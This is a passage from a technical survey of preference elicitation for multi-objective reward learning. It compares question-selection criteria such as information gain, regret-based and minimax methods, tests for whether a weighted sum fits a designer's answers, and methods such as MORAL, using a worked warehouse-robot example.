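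Take the earlier example with candidate weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, all equally likely, and a reliability β of 1.

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A or A again | 0.50 | 0 |
| A or B | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| A or C | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| A or D | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C or D | 0.48 | 0.10 |

Volume removal can't distinguish a useless question from the best one. Information gain selects "A or D". The designer's answer switches at w = 0.5 for both "A or B" and "A or D", but at every other w the score gap between A and D is three times the gap between A and B, so she is less likely to answer "A or D" incorrectly.

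Bıyık and colleagues first compared information gain with volume removal on simulated designers, using 100 random weight vectors in each of four tasks, including driving a car and tossing objects into baskets. The system learned the weights faster with information gain in all four. The simulated designers also gave far fewer wrong answers with information gain than with volume removal, especially early on, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. Letting them answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further.

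Wrong answers are easy to count in a simulation, where the true weights are known. With real people, the researchers instead asked how easy the questions were to answer. They recruited 15 people for two of the simulated tasks and 12 for a physical robot arm, and gave each person 15 questions from each method in random order. People rated the information-gain questions easier in every task. In the two simulated tasks, volume removal also produced significantly more pairs that people couldn't tell apart, and people preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. The samples are small, and participants had ranked the features in plain language beforehand to keep their answers consistent, which a designer in practice may not do.

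These results are from 2019. Information gain has since become the usual standard of comparison, but its theoretical support now looks weaker. Bıyık and colleagues claimed that choosing one question at a time comes close to the best possible sequence. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024), which Bıyık co-wrote, cites a later Bıyık paper for the view that no such guarantee is known.

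### Putting a price on a question

*Asking Easy Questions* also contains a stopping rule. Each question has a cost c(Q), such as the time it takes to answer. The algorithm asks the question with the highest information gain minus cost, IG(Q) − c(Q), and stops when even the highest value is negative.

To use the rule, an engineer has to express the designer's time in bits, and there is no obvious way to convert it. Bıyık and colleagues chose a conversion rate based on when the estimates for 100 simulated designers levelled off. They then tested the rule on 100 new simulated designers, but not on people, and it ended the questioning close to the point where total information minus total time, both in bits, was highest.

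Their proof that the stopping rule is optimal assumes that, because questions overlap, a later one can't be expected to add more than it would have added at the start. This is true when the list of questions is fixed in advance. But the algorithm chooses each question after seeing the last answer, and an answer can make a follow-up worthwhile that wasn't before, so the rule may stop too early.

It can also stop at the wrong policy. Suppose the engineer asks a question only if it is expected to yield more than 0.3 bits. "A or D" would yield 0.55, so the engineer asks it, and a designer with a true w of 0.45 picks D. The probabilities that w is 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 become 0.65, 0.33 and 0.02. The most informative question is now "A or D" again, but it would yield only 0.27 bits, so the engineer stops. The average w is 0.37 and the robot runs D, although the designer prefers C by 0.25 points. The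 loss is small, but "C or D", the question most likely to correct it, now has the lowest information gain of the six pairs. Its answer would reveal little about w, and information gain doesn't measure how an answer would affect what the robot does.

### Questions that could change the decision

Wilde, Kulić and Smith proposed a criterion in 2020 that does take account of it. As Ellis and colleagues describe the method, it looks for two plausible weights that would be costly to confuse:

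maximise P(w₁) × P(w₂) × (regret of π₂ if w₁ is true + regret of π₁ if w₂ is true),

where π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for w₁ and w₂. The designer then compares π₁ with π₂.

For the robot, this criterion also starts with "A or D". After the designer picks D, 0.3 and 0.5 are both still likely. Confusing them would mean a loss of 0.5 either way, so the score is 0.65 × 0.33 × 1.0, or about 0.22. Confusing 0.3 with 0.7 would mean a loss of 3.6 either way, but 0.7 is now so unlikely that the score is only 0.08. So the next question is "C or D". If she picks C, the average w rises to 0.401 and the robot switches to C.

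Computing the criterion requires the best policy for every weight under consideration. For the warehouse robot, this is a table lookup, but for a system that has to train each policy, it could take a great deal of computation.

Ellis and colleagues wanted to keep the focus on behaviour without this expense. Many different weights lead to the same behaviour, so they don't try to tell such weights apart. Their criterion is

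maximise, over questions Q, E[ s(w, w′) ],

where w and w′ are two independent draws from the beliefs the engineer would hold after the answer, and s measures how similarly the two weights treat a set of behaviours. A good question leaves only weights that agree with one another. The calculation needs just one set of samples from the current beliefs, instead of a new set for every possible answer.

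The engineer chooses s, which could compare how two weights rank the behaviours. As w goes from 0 to 1, the robot's four policies appear in only five different orders, and every w between 0.4 and 0.5 gives the order C, D, B, A. Once the engineer knows that w lies in this interval, further questions can't improve a score based only on order, whereas questions chosen by information gain would keep narrowing the interval. (The ranking measure that Ellis and colleagues tested also accounts for the size of the differences in reward.) Alternatively, s could measure how well one weight predicts the answers that a designer with the other weight would give.

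They tested the method on three cases where the designer answers questions in one setting and the system works in another. In the first, most of the features were distributed differently in the new setting. In the second, a robot arm learned where to hold a spoon for a patient, and a different model of arm had to use what it had learned. The third tested whether preferences about writing quality, learned from comments on a Reddit forum about pets' health, carried over to a philosophy forum. The new criterion beat information gain in all three, by up to 85% according to the paper. All the answers came from simulated designers who were right about 95% of the time. Even in the Reddit test, the preferences came from random weights on features such as readability and sentiment, not from readers.

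The choice of s didn't always have the expected effect. On the Reddit data, the version built to predict answers did better on the ranking measure than the version built for that measure. The researchers suspect this happened because the method looks only one question ahead.

### Choosing the environment as well as the pair

Choosing different pairs won't help if all the options perform equally on an objective, as when all four policies wear out the warehouse floor at the same rate. But an engineer could simulate a warehouse with a delicate wooden floor and ask about policies there.

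Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, automate this idea. Their method searches for the environment and the pair of trajectories that together have the highest information gain:

1. Propose an environment, for example a street map on which one stretch of grass has become gravel. The proposals come from Bayesian optimization, which fits a model to the results so far and tries settings that look promising or uncertain.
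2. Draw many weight vectors from the current beliefs and keep a few that differ strongly from one another.
3. Compute the best trajectory in this environment for each of them.
4. Find the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain, and report its score back to step 1.
5. After a set number of proposals, show the designer the best pair found.

With 10 simulated designers, the correlation between true and learned rewards reached 0.998 on a lunar landing game, 0.979 on a task in which a robot carries coffee across a cluttered table, and 0.906 on a delivery route through a town. It passed 0.95 within 4 questions on the first task and within 10 on the second. A baseline that varied the behaviour of its current best guess levelled off at about 0.6. Choosing environments deliberately usually worked better than choosing them at random, but on the delivery task, random environments with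 random trajectories did about as well.

The team then tested the table and delivery tasks with 25 people, who answered six questions per task for each of three methods.

| Median result | CRED | Random environments and trajectories | Variations on the current best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, coffee task | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, delivery task | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
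| Ease of comparison, out of 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's lead over random environments on the coffee task was not statistically significant. The researchers also told participants what to prefer instead of asking for their own preferences. Participants had to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, and the researchers then compared the learned rewards with numerical weights the researchers had chosen. So the study shows that people can convey a clear instruction in six answers, but a designer who is still working out what she wants may need more.

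CRED's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs, because it plans several trajectories in every environment it considers. It also assumes that the designer would make the same trade-off in the imagined environment as in the real one.

### Minimax regret

The criteria so far rely on probabilities for w. An engineer who has none, or who doesn't trust them, can look at the worst case instead. If W is the set of weights that fit the answers so far, the minimax regret is

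MMR(W) = min over π of max over w in W of [ max over π′ of f(V(π′), w) − f(V(π), w) ].

This can be seen as a game in which the engineer picks a policy, and an adversary then picks the weights in W and a rival policy that make the engineer's choice look worst. The engineer's best choice guarantees that, as long as the true weights lie in W, no other policy would have been better by more than MMR(W). The engineer can therefore stop asking questions when this bound is small enough to accept.

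Before the designer answers any questions, w can be anything from 0 to 1. Under a weighted sum, a policy's regret is a convex function of w, so it is largest at one end of the interval of values w can still take.

| Policy | Regret at w = 0 | Regret at w = 1 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 0 | 9 | 9 |

B and C both give the smallest worst case, which is 6. If the designer accepts mixtures, running C on 9 days out of 13 and A on the rest lowers it to about 4.15. The engineer can now check how much each question would reduce the smallest worst case under its least helpful answer.

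| Question | If she picks the first | If she picks the second | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | w is above 0.5; run A, worst case 0.5 | w is below 0.5; run D, worst case 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A or C | w is above 7/13; run A, worst case 0 | w is below 7/13; run D, worst case 0.69 | 0.69 |
| C or D | w is above 0.4; run A, worst case 1.8 | w is below 0.4; run D, worst case 0 | 1.8 |

The question "A or B" has the best guarantee of the three, although B never has the highest weighted sum. "A or D" has the same guarantee because it cuts the interval at the same place, but it is easier to answer, so it is the better choice if the designer might make a mistake.

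Suppose she prefers B to A. The engineer then asks her to choose between C and D. This would have been the least useful question to ask first, but it is now the only one that still helps. If she picks C, w lies between 0.4 and 0.5. C is the best policy throughout that interval, so the minimax regret is 0 and the engineer can stop asking questions without knowing the exact value of w.

Looking only one question ahead has a drawback here. An engineer who insists on zero regret always needs two questions if the first is "A or B". If the first is "A or C", she needs at most two, and only one if she picks A. "A or B" is the better first question only for an engineer who would accept a loss of 0.5.

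The policy that minimises the worst case can also look odd. If a designer has said only that she prefers C to D, the robot will run A, and she might reasonably wonder whether her answer was taken into account. A is the cautious choice by this measure because w could still be as high as 1, where C would lose 6 points.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), brought this approach to decision processes. They elicit the reward for every combination of state and action, which is more detailed than a weight vector. Each reward starts with a lower and an upper bound. They ask "Is this reward at least b?", with b halfway between the bounds, so either answer halves the gap. An analyst can turn this question into a choice between a sure outcome and a gamble, so people don't have to judge numbers directly.

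They compared two ways to choose which reward to ask about. The first picks the reward with the widest gap. The second multiplies each reward's gap by how often the current minimax policy, or the adversary's policy, visits the reward's state and takes its action. A reward that neither policy collects can't affect the regret, however uncertain it is.

Computing the minimax regret is harder here than in the warehouse, because nobody can list all the policies and rewards. Regan and Boutilier start with a short list of adversary moves and find the best policy against those. They then search for the move that gives this policy the most regret, add it to the list and repeat until the search finds nothing worse. That search needs a yes-or-no variable for every state and action, so the exact version is practical only for small problems. A faster approximation had an average error well below 10%.

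On 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, weighting the gaps by visits brought the minimax regret to zero in fewer than 100 questions on average. The policy was already nearly optimal after fewer than 50, and the rest were needed to prove it. This left 68% of the original uncertainty about the rewards. Asking about the widest gap left 16% but reduced the regret more slowly. On a problem of sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action, the regret was almost zero after 200 questions about only 12% of the combinations. The designers were simulated and never made a mistake.

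Regan and Boutilier also tried maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case score, but it needed many more questions. In the warehouse example, w lies between 0 and 0.5 after the answer "B over A". In that range, C's lowest score is 6.0 and D's is 5.5, so maximin picks C. Minimax regret picks D, because D is never more than 0.5 below the best policy, while C could be 2 below.

The guarantee assumes that the designer's true preference lies in the set W. If she answers one question wrongly, or if her trade-off isn't a weighted sum, her true preference may lie outside W, and the worst case can be worse than the engineer believes. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work.

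### Asking while the system is still learning

The minimax calculation above also assumes that the engineer knows all four policies, but a learner that is still exploring does not. Suppose it has found A, B and D but not C, and the designer says that she prefers B to A. Among the three known policies, D is now at least as good as the others for every remaining w, so the regret appears to be zero and the questions stop. Yet C would be better for a designer with a w of 0.45. The stopping rule measures regret only against the policies found so far, and the learner may find better ones later.

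Training everything first would avoid this but waste computation. After the answer "B over A", for example, the system doesn't need to train for weights above 0.5. Alternating between questions and training lets each guide the other. Hayes and colleagues add that alternating also lets a system settle on the designer's preferences earlier, which is important when the system learns while in use.

An early example is interactive Thompson sampling, which Roijers and colleagues introduced in 2017. Ordinary Thompson sampling draws one guess at random from the current beliefs and acts as if it were true, so it sometimes tries uncertain options and gradually settles on the good ones. The interactive version also asks the designer questions while it acts, and assumes that her trade-off is a weighted sum. For the warehouse robot, a guess would be a value vector for each policy and a value for w. If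 policy C is best under one guess and policy D is best under another, the engineer has a reason to ask about C and D.

When a robot learns by trial and error, its recent trajectories may all come from one policy and look much the same. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) identify this as a reason why such learning needs so many questions. They train several policies and ask people to compare trajectories from different ones, choosing pairs by how easily a person can judge which trajectory is closer to the ideal. This applies the concern of *Asking Easy Questions* during training.

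*Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) interleaves the two processes for neural networks. A preprint of the same title by Li and Guo (2024) describes the procedure.

1. Train a set of policies in parallel without asking anything. Each maximises a weighted sum with different weights, spread evenly over the possible range. Discard the dominated ones.
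2. Show the designer two policies. She can prefer either one or call them equal.
3. Fit a Gaussian process, the flexible utility model described earlier, to all her answers.
4. Move the training weights towards the region she seems to like, train again, and return to step 2.

The designer answers one question per round. The first few pairs are random. After that, the algorithm shows her the two policies with the highest values of

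μ(π) + α √( σ(π) × n / n_π ),

where μ and σ are the mean and variance of the policy's predicted utility, n is the number of questions so far, n_π is how many of them involved this policy, and α sets how much to explore. This favours policies that she will probably like, or that she might like and has rarely seen. It doesn't try to learn her utility everywhere, so it shares the aim of the regret-based criteria.

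Li and Guo added the first step because asking from the start didn't work. They explain that the early policies are far from the Pareto front and can mislead the designer. A Gaussian process doesn't assume a weighted sum, so answers about poor policies probably give it little information about good ones. People may also judge differently when every option is bad. Under a fixed weighted sum, early answers would still be useful, because a choice between half-trained policies at (5, 1) and (2, 4) would show whether w is above or below 0.5, exactly as "A or B" does.

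According to its abstract, the 2026 paper tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot and found policies that matched human preferences, such as running like a dog. The paper also reports comparing the method with eight other algorithms on seven standard control tasks and on the design of a system of small power grids.

In the preprint's version, the preference model is more flexible than the set of candidate policies. The Gaussian process could represent a designer who likes B best, but every candidate comes from training on a weighted sum, so she may never get to choose a policy like B. Li and Guo note that other scalarizations can replace the weighted sum. An engineer should consider them if the designer's answers seem hard to reconcile with any weights.

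## Checking whether any weighting fits the answers

An elicitation method returns weights even when no weights describe what the designer wants. Suppose the warehouse designer prefers B to A and B to C. As shown earlier, the first preference requires w to be below 0.5 and the second requires it to be above 4/7, so no weighted sum fits both.

If the engineer treats her answers as error-free, together they rule out every w. B's value vector minus A's is (−3, 3), and B's minus C's is (3, −4). These add up to (0, −1), so B's weighted leads over A and C add up to −(1 − w). That is never positive, so B can't be ahead of both. With more objectives, each answer is still a linear inequality on the weights, as in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models* (2013), and a linear program can find weights that satisfy all the inequalities or prove that none exist.

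The Bradley-Terry model hides the contradiction because it allows any answer to be a mistake. With β = 1, her two answers are most likely at a w of about 0.565. The robot then runs A, although she said B is better. If the engineer asks both questions 50 times and gets the same answers every time, the estimate stays at 0.565 while its standard error shrinks to about 0.03. The engineer therefore becomes more certain of a value that fits her answers badly. At that w, the model gives the original two answers a joint probability of 0.20, lower than the 0.25 from tossing a coin for each.

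Contradictions are usually harder to see than this. Suppose the designer follows the Chebyshev rule with w = 0.65, so she ranks B first, then A, C and D. If she compares all six pairs, any weighted sum with w above 4/7 agrees with five of her answers and disagrees only with "B over A". At β = 1, the most likely w is about 0.72, which gives that answer a 21% chance. She looks like a fairly reliable person who made one mistake, and the robot again runs A.

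### Telling misfit from mistakes

Repeating the question soon shows whether the designer meant her answer or made a slip, as long as she isn't just remembering what she said before. If the weighted sum with w = 0.72 were right, the chance that she would pick B over A five times in a row would be about 1 in 2,400.

Asking people the same question twice also lets us estimate the highest accuracy any model could reach. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people prefer chatbot replies that draw on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and chose the same side in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called one reply much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. If a person gives their more likely answer with probability p each time, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which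 is 0.68 when p is 0.8. So a perfect model would predict only about 80% of such answers, or 85% where people had first called one reply much better.

The researchers fitted a weighted sum of about a dozen features and tested it on people whose answers they had left out. It predicted 72.8% of the strong preferences. That is below 85%, but the weights came from other people, so the weighted sum isn't necessarily the cause. With a single designer, an engineer can hold out some of the designer's own answers. It helps to check which predictions fail as well as how many. Careless errors should occur mostly on close calls, while errors from a wrong rule tend to involve the same kind of option, such as a balanced policy like B.

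Economists have long measured how far a person's purchases are from fitting any utility function, for example by the smallest number of observations they would have to drop. Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no such score can be both continuous and accurate when the utility function only has to be continuous and increasing. Accurate here means that the score is perfect exactly when some function of this kind fits the data. A single score can also mislead the warehouse engineer, who would have to drop only one of the Chebyshev designer's six answers, but that answer decides between B and A.

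Estimating β along with the weights can also reveal misfit. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, using a robot arm that carries a cup to a table. Its software could represent three objectives: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. A perfect simulated demonstration of keeping the cup close to the table led to the right weights and the highest available β. A person's less exact demonstration led to the same weights but a lower β. When a perfect simulated demonstration instead kept the cup away from the person's body, which was not one of the three objectives, the probability spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The researchers suggest that the robot could stop and ask for clarification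 when every weighting has a low β.

For the designer who has said only that she prefers B to A and to C, the best-fitting β is exactly 0, so this test would catch the problem. With all six answers from the Chebyshev designer, the best fit is a β of about 0.4 with all the weight on throughput, so she could pass for someone who answers carelessly and cares only about throughput. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that misfit can look like slight noise when the available objectives explain the input fairly well, and that only much more input would then reveal the misfit.

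### A more flexible model

The most direct way to test a weighted sum is to fit a model that doesn't assume one and see whether it predicts new answers better. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) used a Gaussian process, the flexible utility model described earlier. This model assumes that behaviours with similar features have similar rewards, so an answer about one behaviour is evidence about similar ones. They chose each question by information gain.

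The first experiments simulated designers in two tasks, driving near another car and tossing an object into a basket, with up to 200 questions. When the true reward was linear in the features, a linear model learned faster, but the Gaussian process eventually matched it. When the true reward was quadratic, the Gaussian process did better. The linear model's accuracy then varied widely between runs, depending on how well a linear function could approximate the reward.

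They then asked 10 people to teach a robot a version of mini-golf. Each person gave eight targets different scores, which the robot didn't know, and the robot could vary only the speed and angle of its shot. A reward that is linear in speed and angle is always highest at the edge of the available range, so it can't make the robot aim for a target in the middle.

| Model, after 15 questions | Correct predictions | Rating of the "best" shot, out of 9 |
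|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, chosen questions | 74% | 6.9 |
| Gaussian process, random questions | 62% | 5.1 |
| Linear, chosen questions | 62% | 3.4 |

The linear model still produced a "best" shot for each person, but people generally thought these shots were poor. The predictions cover only five test questions per person, so the difference between 74% and 62% is about six answers out of 50.

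The Gaussian process is more flexible than the linear model, but it needs more answers to reach the same accuracy when the true reward is linear. With random questions, it predicted no better than the linear model. It also requires a lot of computation when there are many features. An engineer could start with a weighted sum and switch to the Gaussian process if it predicts held-out answers clearly better. Bıyık and colleagues suggest tracking the probability that the reward is linear as the questioning proceeds, but left this to future work.

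### When the designer can't decide

All these tests assume that the designer picks one option. Drago and colleagues allow four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or she can't compare them. They reserve the last for a real conflict between objectives, not for a vague question or a lack of information.

A small improvement can help show whether the designer is indifferent between A and D or can't compare them. If she is indifferent, she should prefer a slightly faster version of A, at (10.1, 1), to D. If she can't compare them, she probably still won't be able to choose after such a small improvement. A and D tie only at w = 0.5, so an engineer who records the designer's hesitation as a tie will conclude that w is 0.5 and run C, a policy she wasn't asked about.

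Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model by giving each option a separate utility on every objective. Let δ be the list of differences between the two options' utilities, and d the number of objectives. Each answer has a score:

- first is better: half the sum of δ
- second is better: minus half the sum of δ
- equally good: a
- can't compare: g × √d × (standard deviation of δ) + b

The probability of an answer is the exponential of its score, divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The standard deviation is large when the options differ in opposite directions, so strong conflict makes "can't compare" likely. The constants a and b reflect how readily the designer calls options equal or incomparable, and g reflects how sensitive she is to conflict. The probabilities below use a = 1, b = 0, g = 0.3 and the robot's scores as utilities.

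| Pair | δ | First | Second | Equal | Can't compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and C again | (0, 0) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| C and a policy at (1, 5) | (3, 3) | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| C and D | (3, −2) | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| A and D | (9, −9) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.91 |

This model is harder to fit than the original Bradley-Terry model. Engineers fit such models by minimising a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed answers. In the original model, the loss is convex in the utility difference, which helps an optimiser avoid getting stuck in a poor solution. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model can keep the loss convex and also behave sensibly. Their conditions for sensible behaviour include that "equal" is the most likely answer when the options are the same, and "can't compare" is the most likely when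 one option is far better on some objectives and far worse on others.

To see why, suppose there are two objectives, the options differ by x on one and by −x on the other, and the losses for all four answers are convex.

1. For very large positive or negative x, "can't compare" is the likeliest of four answers, so its probability is at least about 1/4 and its loss stays bounded. A convex function that stays bounded in both directions is constant, so "can't compare" has the same probability p for every x.
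2. At x = 0, "equal" must be likelier than p, so p is below 1/2. At the extremes, "equal" must be less likely than p, so its loss has risen. A convex loss that has started to rise keeps rising without limit, so the probability of "equal" falls to zero in both directions.
3. At the extremes, the two preferences must then share the remaining 1 − p. Each must be less likely than p, so neither can fall below 1 − 2p, which is positive. Their losses stay bounded too, so their probabilities are also constant.
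4. If the other three probabilities are constant, the probability of "equal" must be constant as well, which contradicts step 2.

Fitting may therefore end at a solution that is only locally best. The error bound for such a solution includes a term that grows with the share of "can't compare" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best solution by solving a finite number of convex problems.

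Even unlimited answers wouldn't fully determine the utilities. They determine the sum of each option's utilities, up to a constant. With two objectives, they also determine the separate utilities, except for which objective is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of utilities would produce the same answers. A policy that is best for some weighting of the learned utilities is then guaranteed to be Pareto-optimal only if the weights are close to equal. With three objectives, an approximate guarantee still holds at other weights, but Drago and colleagues call their guarantees vacuous for more than three.

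### Does a system that must act need a complete ranking?

The robot may seem to need a complete ranking, since it has to run some policy even if the designer can't decide. Without one, it can end up with a worse policy. Suppose it switches from A to D because she can't compare them, and then from D to a policy at (9, 0.5), which she can't compare with D either. The final policy is worse than A on both objectives.

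A robot can avoid this without ranking every option, by remembering those it has given up and never switching to one that is worse than any of them. Drago and colleagues cite Amartya Sen's (1997) argument that someone with incomplete preferences should choose any option that no other option beats. By that standard, all four policies are acceptable, and the robot can keep running one of them until the designer decides. They also cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022) in which people who were allowed to defer a choice chose more consistently than people who had to choose.

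A complete ranking is easier to justify when a system learns by maximising a single reward, because every trajectory then needs a number. The sum of the learned utilities is one possible default, since the designer's answers always determine it. But if the engineer records this default as the designer's answer, it will be used as evidence of what she wants in later estimates.

### Finding the cause

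A misfit can come from a wrong scalarization, a missing objective or an unstable preference, and each needs a different remedy.

If the designer gives the same answers every time and a flexible model of the same objectives predicts new answers well, the scalarization is probably wrong. A Chebyshev rule with w between 0.5 and 0.75 would select B, and so would a safety floor of 4. Asking "A or D?" can distinguish the two rules, because a designer who follows the Chebyshev rule prefers A, while one with a floor of 4 rejects A as unsafe.

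If the designer reliably prefers one of two options with identical scores, no rule for combining those scores can explain her preference. Suppose two versions of B both score (7, 4) for throughput and safety, but one follows a fixed route and the other varies it. If she always picks the fixed route, she must care about something that neither objective measures. The engineer should ask her what it is and add it, since a robot that optimises without it may do harm. In the mini-golf study, a linear reward failed with speed and angle as features but could have worked with the distance to each target, which shows that a missing objective can be hard to distinguish from a wrong scalarization.

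Preferences can also change during the questioning. If the designer picks C over A in the first week and A over C in the third, each week's answers may fit some w, but no single w fits both. If she has learned something in between, the later answers should count for more.

Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue this in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on people's judgments. They examined two data sets of ratings from 0 to 100. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 and that of a reworded version at 0. In 16.7% of the 281 cases where the same person rated two equivalent prompts, the ratings differed by more than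 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that a richer noise model would solve this, because the errors weren't random. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. (The scale may explain part of this gap, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent.) They recommend discarding or downweighting answers that don't reflect a preference, and redesigning a question when the answer depends on its wording. They also warn that repeating questions can't detect a misunderstanding. A designer who takes "safety" to mean something other than what the score measures could answer with perfect consistency.

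Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of changing the model. Most algorithms assume that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward, but people may judge how good the robot's decisions were. The researchers showed participants the relevant totals, trained them to judge as the algorithm assumes, or changed only the wording of the question. The first two methods brought the answers close to the assumed model, but rewording had a significant effect only in some settings. In a follow-up, the training didn't carry over to a new task, possibly because it tired people out.

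They stress that they change how people express a preference, not the preference itself. This distinction makes sense if the designer already has a trade-off. If she is still forming one, training her to add up points could create the weighted sum that the engineer then finds, and her answers would pass every consistency test.

When preferences keep changing, the engineer doesn't have to commit to one w. In *Adaptive Alignment*, Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) propose training a set of Pareto-optimal policies in advance and switching between them when the user's reactions, such as facial expressions, suggest a mismatch. If no switch helps, an objective may be missing. They haven't tested the proposal, and they acknowledge that it corrects the system only after it has behaved badly, which may be too late if the robot was running A, with its safety score of 1.

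## Learning the objectives as well as the trade-off

Most of the methods so far need a score for each objective before they can learn the designer's weights. Throughput is easy to count, but to score safety, someone must first decide how much worse a near miss with a person is than a dented shelf. A designer who can't state w may find that just as hard. The overall comparisons used to learn w can't also provide the missing scores.

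### The identification problem

The designer's overall comparison of two policies depends only on their weighted totals, and many combinations of scores and weights give the same totals. Suppose the engineer knows the robot's throughput but not its safety. The table shows a true and a false account of the same designer.

| Policy | Throughput | Safety, true account (w = 0.45) | Safety, false account (w = 0.5) | Total in both |
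|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 5.05 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 3.7 | 5.35 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 8.4 | 6.20 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 10.9 | 5.95 |

Because the totals are identical, both accounts predict the same answer to every overall comparison, with the same chance of a mistake. Showing the designer new policies doesn't help either. The false safety score is 1.1 × safety − 0.1 × throughput, and at equal weights this gives the true total for any policy:

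0.5 × throughput + 0.5 × (1.1 × safety − 0.1 × throughput) = 0.45 × throughput + 0.55 × safety.

If the engineer must also learn throughput, even more combinations of values and weights fit the data. For any invertible matrix M, replacing the value vector V by MV and the weights w by (M⁻¹)ᵀw leaves the total w·V unchanged. In the extreme case, both learned scores equal the total, and every w fits.

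The false scores don't matter if the robot only has to run the policy that this designer likes best today, because the total is enough to select C. They cause errors when somebody uses the scores separately. Under a safety floor of 4, for example, the true scores select B, but the false ones put B's safety at only 3.7 and so select C. A new policy at (9, 4.1) would dominate B, but its false safety score would be 3.61, below B's 3.7, so the engineer would see a trade-off where there isn't one.

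To separate the scores, an engineer needs evidence that depends on something other than this one total. "Can't compare" answers, discussed in the previous section, are one source. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) learns each objective from a different set of demonstrations. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* uses comparisons made under weightings that the system specifies. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) adds questions about one objective at a time. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by treating each person's total as an objective.

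| Work | What a person must be able to do | Who did it in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Peschl and colleagues | Demonstrate one kind of behaviour; say which of two runs is better overall | Simulated people |
| *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* | Compare two runs as if safety counted 70 per cent, then as if it counted 40 per cent, and so on | Simulated people |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | Say which run is safer, which moves more goods and which is better overall | Simulated people |
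| Adikari and colleagues | Compare two runs by one's own priorities, or by stated priorities close to them | Simulated people, and the researchers themselves in one small test |

### Demonstrations first, weights second

MORAL begins with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which trains two networks together for each set of demonstrations. One is a policy that learns to imitate the demonstrator. The other learns to distinguish the imitation from the original, and estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as

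exp(f) / (exp(f) + π),

where f is a learned score for taking that action in that state and π is the probability that the imitating policy would take it. After training, f serves as the reward for that objective. The rest of the procedure resembles the methods for known objectives.

1. Divide each learned reward by the size of the total that its own imitating policy earns, so that no objective dominates merely because its numbers are large.
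2. Start with broad beliefs about the weights, and train one policy on the average weights.
3. Show a person two runs from this training, chosen by volume removal, and ask which is better.
4. Update the beliefs with the Bradley-Terry model, and continue training on the new average.

Peschl and colleagues first tested this in a simulated burning room with six lost people. The robot earned a known reward for time spent at a fire extinguisher. The system used 50 demonstrations to learn the reward for rescuing people. A simulated judge always ranked the run that saved more people higher, and used the fire only to break ties. The researchers compared MORAL with an earlier method that learns a single reward from comparisons alone.

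| | MORAL | Single learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 | 5.62 |
| Score for fighting the fire | 40.1 | 12.3 |
| Comparisons | 25 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | 0 |

The rival method had neither the demonstrations nor the known reward, and the researchers gave it 1,000 comparisons to compensate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of separate objectives. It does suggest that finding the weights takes few comparisons once the system has the objectives. After only 10 comparisons, MORAL consistently saved everyone, though it spent less time on the fire.

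In a larger test, a robot had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles on a floor scattered with vases. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. After 25 comparisons, the robot usually came close to the simulated judge's preferred ratio of tasks. When the judge answered at random 10% of the time, the robot matched that ratio much less closely.

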